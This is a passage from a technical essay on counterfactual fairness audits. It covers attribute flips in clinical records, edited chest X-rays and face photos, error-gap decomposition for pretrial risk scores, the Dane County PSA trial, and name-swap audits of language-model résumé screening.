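Flipping one attribute measures a model's direct use of that column. It works well for this narrow purpose and needs no causal assumptions, because the evaluator only has to run the model twice. But it leaves out information about the same attribute in other columns. For example, after an evaluator changes a patient's record from Hispanic to white, it may still list Spanish as the patient's language. In the emergency department, 56% of Spanish speakers' visits involved a long wait, compared with 47% of English speakers'.

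Suppose 40% of a hospital's Hispanic patients speak Spanish and no other patients do. One model adds 4 points to every Hispanic patient's predicted risk, and another adds 10 points to every Spanish speaker's. Both raise the average predicted risk of Hispanic patients by 4 points, but changing only the ethnicity column shifts the first model's predictions by 4 points and leaves the second's unchanged.

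Software testers use the same flip to search for individual failures. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) defines an "individual discriminatory instance" as a record whose prediction changes when only the sensitive column does. In its example, a model predicts an income above $50,000 for a person aged 33 but not for an otherwise identical person aged 23. However, 33-year-olds tend to earn more than 23-year-olds, so an accurate model would often fail this test. *TabChange* (2026) warns that changing the sensitive column without adjusting related ones can undermine the validity of such tests, and it presents a method for making more realistic changes.

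### Patients who may not exist

Clinicians have a further objection. In *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2023) think that changing only a patient's sex can produce a "phantom" patient who is unlikely to exist, because women and men differ biologically. They accept that the same change may make sense for an applicant in a hiring model. In a medical record, however, changing the sex to male could leave a recent pregnancy listed. The model learned nothing about such patients in training, so its prediction for one is a guess, and a changed prediction may reflect only how unusual the record is.

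This is a good reason to distrust flipping the sex attribute in records with many sex-specific diagnoses. It matters less for the emergency-department model, whose covariates, such as arrival by ambulance, mostly apply to either sex.

Lenders face the same difficulty with race and zip code. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) matches each applicant with a real one from the other group who has similar finances, instead of inventing one. The two may live in different neighborhoods, so this comparison can detect a model that uses zip code as a stand-in for race. But it no longer isolates the effect of race, because matched applicants can also differ in other ways.

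Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, compared flipping one attribute with more elaborate counterfactuals. One of their datasets covers 1,686 young children whom doctors assessed for urinary tract infection. They made one set of records in which only race was changed. In a second set, made for a sample of the children, a language model also changed anything it predicted race would affect. They used the differences to shift the predictive model's internal activations so that race would matter less.

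With plain flips, the average effect of race on the predicted probability fell by 15 points, but accuracy fell by 5.5 points. With the language model's records, the effect fell by only 2 points and accuracy did not change. Anderson and colleagues suggest that flips produce unrealistic records, so the correction removes more than the effect of race. This explanation is less convincing here than it would be for more detailed data, because seven yes-or-no columns allow only 128 different records, and most flipped records probably match some real child. The language model did not reliably produce realistic records either. The researchers discarded 127 of its 398 records for violating a causal graph estimated from the data.

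### Equal predictions only where the outcome is equal

Flipping an attribute can also change what the correct prediction is. If staff keep women waiting longer because they are women, an accurate model should predict a shorter wait when a patient's record is changed from female to male. Wang and colleagues scored the changed records against the actual waits, so they would have counted that correct prediction as an error.

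Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, proposed a criterion that allows for this. (Pfohl later led the work on case mix described above.) Their "individual equalized counterfactual odds" requires the same prediction for a patient and for the patient's counterfactual version only if both would have the same outcome. With Y(a) for the outcome under attribute a, the condition is

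P(Ŷ(a) = 1 | X = x, Y(a) = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = 1 | X = x, Y(a′) = y, A = a)

A hypothetical example with four women shows how this differs from Kusner's criterion. All four had long waits, and the model flagged all of them. The table lists their counterfactual waits as if they were known.

| Patient | Wait if she were a man | Prediction if she were a man | Kusner's criterion | Pfohl's criterion |
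|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long | Long | Met | Met |
| 2 | Long | Short | Violated | Violated |
| 3 | Short | Short | Violated | Doesn't apply |
| 4 | Short | Long | Met | Doesn't apply |

A perfect model would treat the third patient exactly as shown, so it would violate Kusner's criterion but not Pfohl's. Pfohl's criterion suits a hospital that needs accurate predictions, but it doesn't help the third patient if her long wait was itself discrimination, because it takes the outcome as given. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that past discrimination can corrupt outcomes, in which case predicting them more accurately may do further harm.

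Besides flipping the attribute, an evaluator applying the criterion must know what each patient's outcome would have been under another race or sex, which no hospital has recorded. Pfohl and colleagues estimated it with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few hidden factors and learns to rebuild the record from them. They assumed that the hidden factors and the protected attribute produce everything in the record, including the outcome. To create a counterfactual, they inferred a patient's hidden factors, switched the attribute and generated a new outcome.

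They applied this to 129,633 adults admitted to Stanford's hospital, whose records contained 368,117 possible entries. One model predicted a stay of at least seven days (20% of patients), and another predicted death in the hospital (2.3%). Before any correction for fairness, changing Black patients to any other group lowered their average predicted chance of a long stay, even among patients whose outcome stayed the same. The researchers then added a penalty for such differences in training. These are the results for race and ethnicity:

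| Model | AUROC, long stay | AUROC, death |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.851 | 0.893 |
| Model built on the hidden factors, no penalty | 0.843 | 0.859 |
| The same, with the strongest penalty | 0.843 | 0.800 |

The penalty reduced measured unfairness by more than 99% for both outcomes. It did not lower AUROC for long stays, but it lowered it considerably for deaths. More than a third of the total AUROC loss for deaths came from switching to hidden factors, before the penalty was applied.

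That 99% depends entirely on the autoencoder. Like the law-school equations, the autoencoder can fit the recorded data and still be wrong about what a patient's data would be if the patient were of another race. A predictor that passes the test may therefore be unfair, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. This method addresses the question clinicians care about, but its answer is uncertain. I would first run the flip, which gives a definite answer to a smaller question, and treat this method's result as exploratory.

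### Changing race in a chest X-ray

To test whether a diagnostic model uses the racial signal in a chest X-ray, an evaluator has to edit the image, because it has no separate race field to flip.

In *AI alignment in medical imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026) built a system to do this with scans from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, the two datasets that Glocker and colleagues had studied.

1. An encoder compresses the scan into a numerical code.
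2. A second network shifts the code to remove information about the patient's self-reported race.
3. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, rebuilds the scan for a chosen race: Asian, Black or white.
4. The diagnostic model reads the rebuilt scans, and a paired t-test checks whether its predictions vary with race.

The researchers first tried the test on synthetic data, where they knew how each of 1,000 models would respond to a change in the attribute. They called a model biased if the change altered its expected prediction in more than a fifth of cases. The test flagged 96% of the biased models and 22% of the rest. It should flag only 5% of models that ignore the attribute completely. But some of the 22% were not really false alarms, because a model that responds to the attribute in a tenth of cases also counts as "fair".

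Among 100 diagnostic models for each dataset, the test flagged about 96% of biased models and 15% of the rest on the X-rays. The evidence is weaker than these rates suggest because nobody knows how the models would respond to a true change of race. Ma and colleagues instead sorted the models into biased and fair with the help of codes from their own image generator. If the generator misrepresents race, the test and the sorting could both be wrong in the same way.

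The published formula for the test also appears to contain a mistake. It sets a quantity calculated for one racial group equal to the sum of that quantity over all three groups. A model that ignored race would give the same value for each group, so the sum would be three times too large. A hospital should check what the public code calculates before relying on the test.

### Did the edit change only race?

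The reliability of any such audit depends on the edited images. Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024) note in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* that there is no true counterfactual image to compare them with. Ma and colleagues ran several indirect checks.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does a separate network see the intended race in the edited scan? | Yes, in 89% to 94% of scans |
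| Can a network tell scans converted to another race from real ones? | Barely (AUROC 0.54 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance) |
| Can a network that separates racial groups in real scans (0.96 to 0.98) still do so after one group's scans are converted? | Barely (0.55 to 0.59) |
| Can a network read race from the code after the second step (0.79 to 0.89 before it)? | Hardly at all (0.50 to 0.55) |

These results show that the edited scans look real and that the racial signal changed as intended, but not that the disease stayed the same. An edit that erased a small pocket of fluid around the lungs could pass every check, including the comparison of converted scans with real ones, which used only healthy patients. If the diagnostic model then changed its answer, the test would attribute the change to race even though the model had correctly detected that the fluid was gone. Ma and colleagues recognize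 that altered anatomy could make the test wrong in either direction. They recommend having radiologists examine the images but report no such review.

Black and white patients in these datasets also differ in age, which may be a problem. A code with no information about race can't keep that difference, so the generator may restore it by making a scan look younger when it converts the patient from white to Black. A diagnostic model that responds to age, as it probably should, would then seem to respond to race.

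### Faces, beards and hair length

People can check photographs of faces more easily than X-rays. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) used an image editor that follows written instructions to change the apparent sex of people in photographs from two public collections, CelebA and LFW. Five reviewers then judged each pair of original and edited photographs against a list of features such as facial hair, jawline and hairline. The researchers kept the pairs that at least three reviewers accepted, which left only 230 of 720 CelebA pairs and 144 of 632 LFW pairs.

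Five other people examined the surviving pairs. By majority vote, the editor had changed sex correctly in 97% of the CelebA pairs and 99% of the LFW pairs. Blond hair, gray hair and smiling had stayed the same in 96% and 94% of cases on average, respectively. Human review is a much better check than a neural network's output, but it covered only three features that should not change. Because so many pairs were rejected, the audit also describes only faces that the software edits well.

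Jung and colleagues used the pairs to test models that predict whether a person has blond hair (CelebA) or is smiling (LFW). They compared an ordinary model with one trained to give the same answer for both versions of a photograph. On the original photographs, they calculated the equalized odds gap, which is the larger of two differences between the sexes, one in true positive rate and the other in false positive rate.

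| Model | Predictions that change with sex, CelebA | Equalized odds gap, CelebA | Predictions that change with sex, LFW | Equalized odds gap, LFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 47 points | 18% | 8 points |
| Trained on pairs | 3% | 51 points | 9% | 9 points |
| Trained on pairs, with the researchers' correction | 4% | 13 points | 8% | 2 points |

Training on pairs made the models much less sensitive to the edit, but the gaps between women and men grew slightly. Chance might explain such small increases, but it is less likely to explain why the gaps didn't shrink. A model can therefore do well on counterfactual pairs while its errors remain very unequal.

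The researchers attribute this to hair length. The editor changes beards and jawlines but is supposed to leave hair length alone. A model trained to ignore the edited features can therefore rely more on hair length, which still differs between women and men in the original photographs. To test this, the researchers edited hair length instead of sex. The edit changed 15% of the ordinary model's predictions and 20% of the predictions from the model trained on pairs. It changed 11% of predictions from the corrected model, which is also trained to match the ordinary model's average response to each pair.

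They also prove that a counterfactually fair model's equalized odds gap can't exceed a limit set by the model's sensitivity to features like hair length. Anthis and Veitch had found conditions under which counterfactual fairness guarantees equalized odds, but those conditions exclude features associated with sex but not caused by it.

Whether hair length is such a feature depends on what "sex" means. Jung and colleagues use the word for bodily traits, which don't make hair longer. Someone who thinks sex includes social expectations about women would call long hair a consequence of sex and say the editor should have changed it too.

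## Pretrial risk scores: splitting an error gap by its causes

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the person can go home until the case is resolved. Some courts give the judge a risk score that predicts whether the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. An evaluator can imagine changing the defendant's race to learn where a gap in the score's error rates comes from. The evaluator can also imagine changing the judge's decision, which determines whose behavior the evaluator can observe.

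ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS found a gap in false positive rates but could not show what caused it. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, use an extreme case to explain why that matters. Suppose that every Black defendant in a county is under 25 and has a prior conviction, while every white defendant is 25 or older and has none. One tool flags people by race, another by prior convictions and a third by age. All three flag every Black defendant and no white defendant, so they have the same 100-point gap in false positive rates, and equalized odds cannot be used to distinguish them.

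### From one rate to the other in three steps

Zhang and Bareinboim split the gap into three parts. The direct part comes from the tool's use of race. The indirect part comes from features that race influences, such as prior convictions. The spurious part comes from features associated with race but not caused by it, such as age.

In an invented example, a tool has a 10% chance of flagging a person, plus 5 percentage points if they are Black, 10 for each prior conviction and 20 if they are under 25. White defendants who don't reoffend have one conviction on average, and 20% of them are under 25. Had they been Black, they would have averaged two convictions, perhaps because of heavier policing. Black defendants who don't reoffend also average two convictions, but 40% of them are under 25.

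| People who don't reoffend | False positive rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants as they are | 24% | |
| The same people, with the tool told they are Black | 29% | 5 points (direct) |
| The same people, also with the convictions they would have had if Black | 39% | 10 points (indirect) |
| Actual Black defendants | 43% | 4 points (spurious) |

In symbols, let r be white and r′ Black, and let C(r) be the convictions a person would have as a member of race r. Ŷ(r′, C(r)) is the prediction when the tool receives race r′ but the convictions that go with r. Among people who don't reoffend (Y = 0), the parts are

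direct = P(Ŷ(r′, C(r)) = 1 | r, Y = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | r, Y = 0)

indirect = P(Ŷ(r′) = 1 | r, Y = 0) − P(Ŷ(r′, C(r)) = 1 | r, Y = 0)

spurious = P(Ŷ = 1 | r′, Y = 0) − P(Ŷ(r′) = 1 | r, Y = 0)

When the parts are added, the middle terms cancel and leave the observed gap, for any tool and any causal model. Zhang and Bareinboim measure the last two parts in the opposite direction, from Black to white, so their formula subtracts them: 5 − (−10) − (−4) = 19. They call the parts "counterfactual error rates", but "path-specific error rates" is a better name here because the parts are calculated from the outcomes that occurred, not from Y⁰.

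The order of the steps can change how the gap is split. Suppose a different tool adds 10 points for each conviction of a white defendant and 15 for each conviction of a Black defendant, and uses nothing else. If the evaluator changes race first, the direct part is 5 points and the indirect part is 15. If the evaluator changes convictions first, each part is 10 points. Zhang and Bareinboim list four valid ways to split the same gap, so an evaluator should report more than one.

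The indirect part can also combine influences that people would judge differently. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) gives a hiring example in which gender affects both education and hobbies. The survey treats education as a legitimate reason for a decision, but hobbies as a stand-in for gender. An analyst can measure the effect of each route separately, but must first decide which routes are fair.

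### The direct part in a table of hires

The same survey calculates a direct part for five women whom an employer should hire. It supplies the predictions that nobody could observe in practice.

| Woman | Treated as a woman, with the education and hobby she would have had as a man | Treated as a man, with the same education and hobby |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hire | Hire |
| 2 | Hire | Hire |
| 3 | Hire | Hire |
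| 4 | Hire | Reject |
| 5 | Reject | Reject |

The columns differ only in the gender given to the model. The direct part is the difference in the rate of correct hires, 4/5 − 3/5 = 1/5. The rate of wrongful rejections is 1/5 in the first column and 2/5 in the second, so being a woman directly lowers it by 20 percentage points. The survey misinterprets the direct part as a higher direct error rate for women.

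The table illustrates only the arithmetic. If women 1 and 4 had been men, they would have had the same education and hobby as each other, yet the model would have treated them differently, which a model with fixed rules could not do.

### What the data must reveal

Even if race can be a cause, the evaluator has to find out how many convictions white defendants would have had if they had been Black. An evaluator who knew the full structural causal model could calculate this. Zhang and Bareinboim also derive formulas that use just the causal graph and ordinary records, but the formulas work only with covariates that make the two groups comparable.

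For a tool that uses prior convictions, their graph has no such covariates. Convictions make reoffending more likely, so limiting the comparison to people who didn't reoffend tends to exclude those with many convictions. The Black defendants who remain may therefore have fewer convictions than the white defendants would have had if they had been Black. Adjusting for age and sex doesn't remove this selection.

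The method works if the tool doesn't use convictions, but many pretrial tools depend on them. If a tool uses convictions and not race, its direct part is zero by definition. The whole gap then consists of the indirect and spurious parts, which these formulas cannot separate.

The graph also assumes that the unobserved factors behind race, convictions and reoffending are independent of one another, apart from those linking race to age and sex. In a public review of *Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (2018), a referee for the machine learning conference NIPS points out that no randomized experiment can test this kind of assumption. The referee also asks whether it is reasonable to assume that the recidivism data have no unmeasured confounders. It probably isn't, because policing in a person's neighborhood could affect both their past convictions and their chance of a new arrest.

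Rho and colleagues calculate bounds for attribute-based measures. They also apply a similar three-way split to the recidivism scores themselves, without conditioning on whether people reoffended. They say their algorithm works for any counterfactual probability, which would include path-specific error rates.

### Simulated data and Broward County

Zhang and Bareinboim first tested their method on simulated data with a known causal model. They trained an ordinary classifier and another whose false positive gap had to be half as large. A negative number means fewer false positives in the disadvantaged group.

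| Classifier | Accuracy | Gap | Direct part | Other two parts together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.4% | −48 points | +38 points | −86 points |
| Gap halved | 90.4% | −24 points | +62 points | −86 points |
| Each part halved | 90.1% | −24 points | +19 points | −43 points |

The second classifier halved the gap but made direct discrimination much worse. It left the other two parts of the gap alone and offset them by penalizing the disadvantaged group more heavily for its group membership. An audit of observed error rates would have counted this as progress. The third classifier achieved the same gap by shrinking all three parts, and lost 0.3 points of accuracy.

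The real data are ProPublica's published records for Broward County, Florida, which cover more than 11,000 people assessed before trial in 2013 and 2014. Zhang and Bareinboim used only the Black and white defendants. They trained their own models to predict reoffending within two years, so the results don't describe COMPAS itself.

With race, demographics and prior convictions as inputs, an ordinary model was 74.6% accurate and had a gap of −7.7 points. Requiring a gap of at most 1 point reduced accuracy to 73.7%. The researchers could not estimate the direct part for either model, because both used convictions. They therefore removed convictions and trained three more models:

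| Model without convictions | Direct part |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | −6.6 points |
| Gap limited to 1 point | +1.5 points |
| Direct part limited to 1 point | −0.1 points |

The last model was 72.1% accurate. Limiting the gap reduced direct discrimination here too, unlike in the simulation, but not to the required level.

By the paper's definition, a gap of −7.7 points means that the model raised fewer false alarms for Black defendants, the reverse of what ProPublica found for COMPAS. The paper does not explain this difference. The researchers may have coded race the other way around, so the sizes of these effects are more trustworthy than their directions.

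### Outcomes hidden by detention

The split also treats recorded reoffending as what would have happened without detention. A person in jail has little opportunity to commit a crime outside or miss a court date, so detention can make a correct flag look like a false alarm, as investigations did at the child-welfare hotline. If judges detain more Black defendants, the split attributes the extra errors to race, convictions or age, even though the judges' decisions caused them.

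Here Y⁰ is what the person would do if released, which we can't observe for people the judge detains. Ben-Michael, Greiner and their co-authors call this the selective labels problem.

Exchangeability is especially doubtful in court. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge reads a police officer's sworn account of the incident. A defense lawyer may describe the person's job, family and time in the community, and a prosecutor may add details about the arrest. Most of this information is not in the dataset.

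### Principal fairness

Counterfactual error rates use only what people would do if released. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, also consider what they would do if detained. They divide people into four groups, called principal strata, according to both potential outcomes. A decision satisfies principal fairness if, within each stratum, it does not depend on the protected attribute:

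P(D = 1 | Y⁰, Y¹, G) = P(D = 1 | Y⁰, Y¹)

D = 1 means detention. Their numerical example has 500 people in each group and meets the condition:

| When the person would commit a new crime | Group A, detained | Group B, detained |
|---|---|---|
| Whether detained or released ("dangerous") | 120 of 150 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Only if released ("preventable") | 70 of 140 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
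| Only if detained ("backlash") | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Never ("safe") | 30 of 150 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

The example still fails counterfactual equalized odds. Among people who would commit a crime if released, the judge detains 190 of 290 in Group A (66%) and 160 of 260 in Group B (62%). The rates differ because Group A has more dangerous people and fewer preventable ones, and the judge detains dangerous people more often.

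Imai and Jiang argue that a judge should treat people alike if the decision would affect them alike. This principle is appealing, but it can permit unreasonable decisions. In the example, the judge detains people in the "dangerous" stratum most often, although detaining them prevents no crime by definition, and Group A bears more of that detention. These decisions still satisfy principal fairness because it requires only that both groups receive the same treatment within each stratum.

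Another of their examples shows that a decision can satisfy principal fairness while depending openly on race. Each person has a characteristic X that is unrelated to the strata. X is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population, but high values are more common in Group 1. A judge detains members of Group 1 if X is at least 0.8 and members of Group 0 if it is at least 0.4. In every stratum, the judge detains 36% of each group. But the judge would detain 20% of people if everyone belonged to Group 1 and 60% if everyone belonged to Group 0, so the rule is unfair if the evaluator changes group membership. A common cutoff of 0.4 would remove this dependence, but the judge would then detain 84% of Group 1 and 36% of Group 0, which is unfair if the evaluator compares people by how detention would affect them.

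Nobody observes both potential outcomes, so an evaluator has to estimate the size of each stratum. Imai and Jiang assume exchangeability and monotonicity. Monotonicity here means that detention never causes a crime, so the backlash stratum is empty. Suppose that, after adjustment for covariates, 40% of a group would commit a crime if released and 10% if detained. Then 10% are dangerous, 30% are preventable and 60% are safe. If 45% of the whole group were released and committed no crime, they must all be safe. The judge therefore detained the other 15 of every 60 safe people, or 25%. Comparing this figure across groups tests principal fairness for safe people.

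### The Dane County experiment

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe is the first real-world randomized trial of a risk score's effect on judges. The score is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses criminal history and age but not race or sex. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and separately flags an elevated risk of violent crime. A formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court).

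Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not manipulate them. Assignment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published analysis uses interim data on 1,891 people, one case each, from the trial's first 12 months, with a year of follow-up.

The published counts give these rates of cash bail:

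| Group | People | Cash bail without the PSA | Cash bail with the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 757 | 24% | 27% |
| Non-white men | 734 | 29% | 30% |
| White women | 246 | 21% | 21% |
| Non-white women | 154 | 21% | 8% |
| Everyone | 1,891 | 25% | 26% |

Imai and colleagues conclude that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or defendants' later behavior. They found suggestive evidence that it made the judge more lenient toward women at every level of risk and stricter toward riskier men, so it seemed to widen an existing difference between the sexes. It did not substantially affect racial differences.

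The evidence about sex is weak. The gap in cash bail between men and women widened by about 7 points, but a rough standard error for that change is 4.5 points. The large drop among non-white women is based on 17 women with cash bail in one arm and 6 in the other. Imai and colleagues did not analyze white and non-white women separately because there were too few of them.

To judge whether the PSA improved decisions, the evaluator needs to know whether it led to more bail for preventable arrestees and less for safe ones, which even a clear change in bail rates would not show. Randomization reveals the direction of these effects if two further assumptions hold. Cash bail must never cause a crime, and the PSA must influence arrestees' behavior only through the bail decision. Under these assumptions, if showing the PSA lowers the crime rate, it must have led the judge to require bail from more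 of the preventable arrestees. The second assumption could fail because the judge can also order drug tests or monitoring, which the analysis ignores.

The size of the effect is much harder to determine. It equals the fall in the crime rate divided by the preventable share of people. The rate of new crimes was 28.0% without the PSA and 27.3% with it, a fall of 0.7 percentage points that could easily be chance. The same counts are consistent with a preventable share anywhere from 0.7% to 41%, so even without sampling error, the effect on bail for preventable people could be anywhere from 2 to 100 points.

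To get a single estimate, Imai and colleagues assume exchangeability, and their findings about leniency at different levels of risk depend on this assumption. They concede that the lawyers' information may violate it, and they provide a sensitivity analysis that allows hidden factors to influence both bail and behavior.

### The judge, the score or both

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the judge alone, the judge with the PSA and the PSA alone, using a slightly updated version of the same interim data. It counts a decision as wrong if the judge requires cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or gives a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime.

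Nobody can observe the first kind of error. Randomization nevertheless reveals how much the PSA changes its frequency, as the earlier counts for new crimes illustrate:

| Result | Without the PSA (943 people) | With the PSA (948 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 22.38% | 21.31% |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.39% | 53.06% |
| Cash bail, behavior on a signature bond unknown | 25.24% | 25.63% |

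1. Missed crimes, in the first row, fell by 1.07 points.
2. Because case numbers decided who was in which arm, the share of people who would behave well on a signature bond should be the same in both.
3. Each of these people either received a signature bond, and appears in the second row, or received unnecessary cash bail.
4. The second row rose by 0.67 points, so unnecessary bail must have fallen by 0.67 points.

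Total errors fell by about 1.7 points. This estimate does not require exchangeability between people with and without cash bail, but its standard error is nearly 4 points, so the PSA might have prevented many errors or added some. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using a doubly robust estimator, found no significant improvement. The interim data are too limited to show that the PSA makes no difference.

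The judge disagreed with the PSA in 30% of cases without seeing it and in 25% after seeing it. When they disagreed, the PSA was usually harsher. In the arm where the judge did not see the PSA, it recommended cash bail for 36% of people, while the judge required cash bail for 25%.

No arm of the trial used the PSA alone to make decisions, so its performance can only be bounded. Without the PSA, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and their behavior is known. If 15 of them committed a violent crime, the PSA would have been right about those 15 and wrong about the other 180, making 165 more errors than the judge. In another 89 cases, the judge required cash bail and the PSA recommended a signature bond. Even if the PSA was right about all 89, it would have made 76 more errors than the judge overall.

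With sharper bounds that use both arms, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting violent crime and missed court dates. They also found that a large language model of the time did worse than the judge.

These comparisons treat unnecessary bail and a missed crime as equally serious. By that standard, giving everyone a signature bond would beat the judge whenever fewer than half of the people given cash bail would have offended on a signature bond. This is almost certainly true for violent crime, which occurred in only 6% of cases. The researchers' method allows other weights, and a court that considers a missed violent crime much worse than unnecessary bail could reach a different conclusion about the PSA.

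### What the trial can reveal about racial gaps

An evaluator could repeat the four-step calculation within each racial group. That would show whether the PSA changes the share of Black arrestees who receive unnecessary bail, but not whether the judge's counterfactual false positive rate is higher for Black arrestees than for white ones.

The counts for all arrestees put much tighter bounds on the change in the judge's cFPR than on the rate itself. If cash bail never causes a crime, between 53% and 72% of arrestees would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Dividing the fall of 0.67 points by these shares gives a fall of 0.9 to 1.3 points in the cFPR. Without the PSA, the rate itself could be anywhere from 1% to 27%. Two racial groups with ranges this wide could have the same rate or rates about 25 points apart. To narrow the ranges, an evaluator would have to assume exchangeability,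 assume a limit on how badly it fails, or persuade a court to choose at random whom to release.

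## Résumé screening by language models: swapping the name

In a name-swap audit of a language model that screens résumés, the auditor submits one résumé under names associated with different groups and compares the outputs. This is possible because the model can process the same document any number of times, whereas a judge decides each defendant's case once, so nobody can see how the same case would have gone under other conditions.

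A name-swapping audit avoids most of the assumptions needed in the earlier cases. The auditor writes the input, so the two versions differ only in the name, which ensures exchangeability by design. Every résumé gets every name, which ensures positivity. The audit needs no treatment variable because it measures the model's output, not what later happens to the applicant. It also needs no causal graph because it measures the effect of a name on a page, not the effect of race on someone's schooling. Swapping the name leaves in place any effect race has already had on the rest of the résumé, as flipping the columns did in the hospital records.

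### Letters to employers

Researchers swapped names on résumés before language models existed. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered over 1,300 job ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They took distinctively Black and white names from Massachusetts birth records, asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested, and assigned the names to résumés at random. Applicants with white names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while applicants with Black names had to send about 15. A white name brought as many additional callbacks as eight more years of experience.

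An employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so the researchers typically sent four different résumés to each ad and relied on random assignment to make the groups comparable on average. An auditor of a language model can submit each résumé under both names and compare the results.

Bertrand and Mullainathan also varied the quality of the résumés. A better résumé brought nearly 30% more callbacks under a white name, but made less difference under a Black one. Few audits of language models have tested whether the benefit of a better résumé depends on the name, because the test requires knowing which applicants are better.

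### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar experiment on 14 language models. They used 6,006 real US postings for entry-level jobs and made up four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

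The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, accepted résumés with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men, while most later models favored women, one of them by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between model generations and suggest that developers' alignment efforts may have caused it. The later results are consistent enough to be convincing, but the evidence for the earlier pattern comes from a single model.

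They also note that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is larger than the 1.6 points that Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters found among large US employers. Comparing the gaps in points can mislead, because GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of applicants. In relative terms, white names got about 2% more approvals from the model, compared with 50% more callbacks from employers in the 2004 study.

The published counts also show how often the two applicants in a pair got different answers:

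| Model | Applicants approved | Gap (white minus Black) | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 points | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 points | 15.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 points | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 points | 7.4% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 points | 11.7% |

GPT-oss-120b has no detectable gap between Black and white names, but it gave different answers in 2,803 pairs. It approved so few people that these pairs make up a large share of its approvals. It rejected roughly 45% of the applicants it had approved under a white name when they had a Black name, and about as many the other way round. Gemma-4-31B changed its answer least often but has a statistically significant gap.

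The changes in decisions after a name swap may have nothing to do with race. Gao and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero and treated the decisions as deterministic. But zero temperature doesn't guarantee identical answers, and the study includes no reruns of identical résumés to show how often a model's decision changes.

### One comparison, with a rerun

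Suppose an auditor submits 10,000 résumés to a model, once under a white name and once under a Black one:

| | Black name, yes | Black name, no |
|---|---|---|
| White name, yes | 4,600 | 500 |
| White name, no | 400 | 4,500 |

The model approves 51% of the résumés under white names and 50% under Black names, a mean difference of 1 point. Swapping the name flips the decision for 900 résumés, or 9%. When the auditor runs every résumé again under the same name, 8% of the decisions flip.

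It is tempting to subtract and conclude that the name matters for 1% of applicants. To see what the extra 1% means, let p be the chance that the model says yes to a particular résumé under the white name, and q the chance under the Black name. If the runs are independent,

chance of a flip between names = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

chance of a flip on a rerun, averaged over the two names = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

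difference = (p − q)²

The excess flip rate is therefore the squared effect of the name, averaged over all the résumés. If the name changed everyone's chance by the same 1 point, the excess would be 0.01%, too small for an auditor to notice. An excess of 1% means that the name has a large effect on some applicants. For instance, a white name might raise the chance of a yes by 50 points for 3% of résumés, lower it by 50 points for another 1% and make no difference to the rest. That would produce both the 1-point gap and the 1% excess.

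If 9% of decisions had also flipped on a rerun, the auditor would have no evidence of such large individual effects. The 1-point gap could still be real, because random variation affects both names and averages out. Reruns are therefore most useful for interpreting flips, but they also matter for the definition of counterfactual fairness by Kusner and his co-authors, which compares the distributions of possible predictions. A model that decided every application by coin toss would flip about half its decisions when the name was swapped and still satisfy that definition.

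### Summaries that change without favoring a group

Some employers use a language model to summarize applications for a recruiter or another model to judge. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models write nearly a million summaries of synthetic résumés bearing names associated with eight combinations of race and sex. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth about how well the applicant suited the job.

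The factual sentences stayed largely accurate whatever the name, but the fourth sentence sometimes changed. For one applicant to a chief executive job, the Llama model used the phrase "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's. Only the second phrase presents managing staff as something the applicant has already done.
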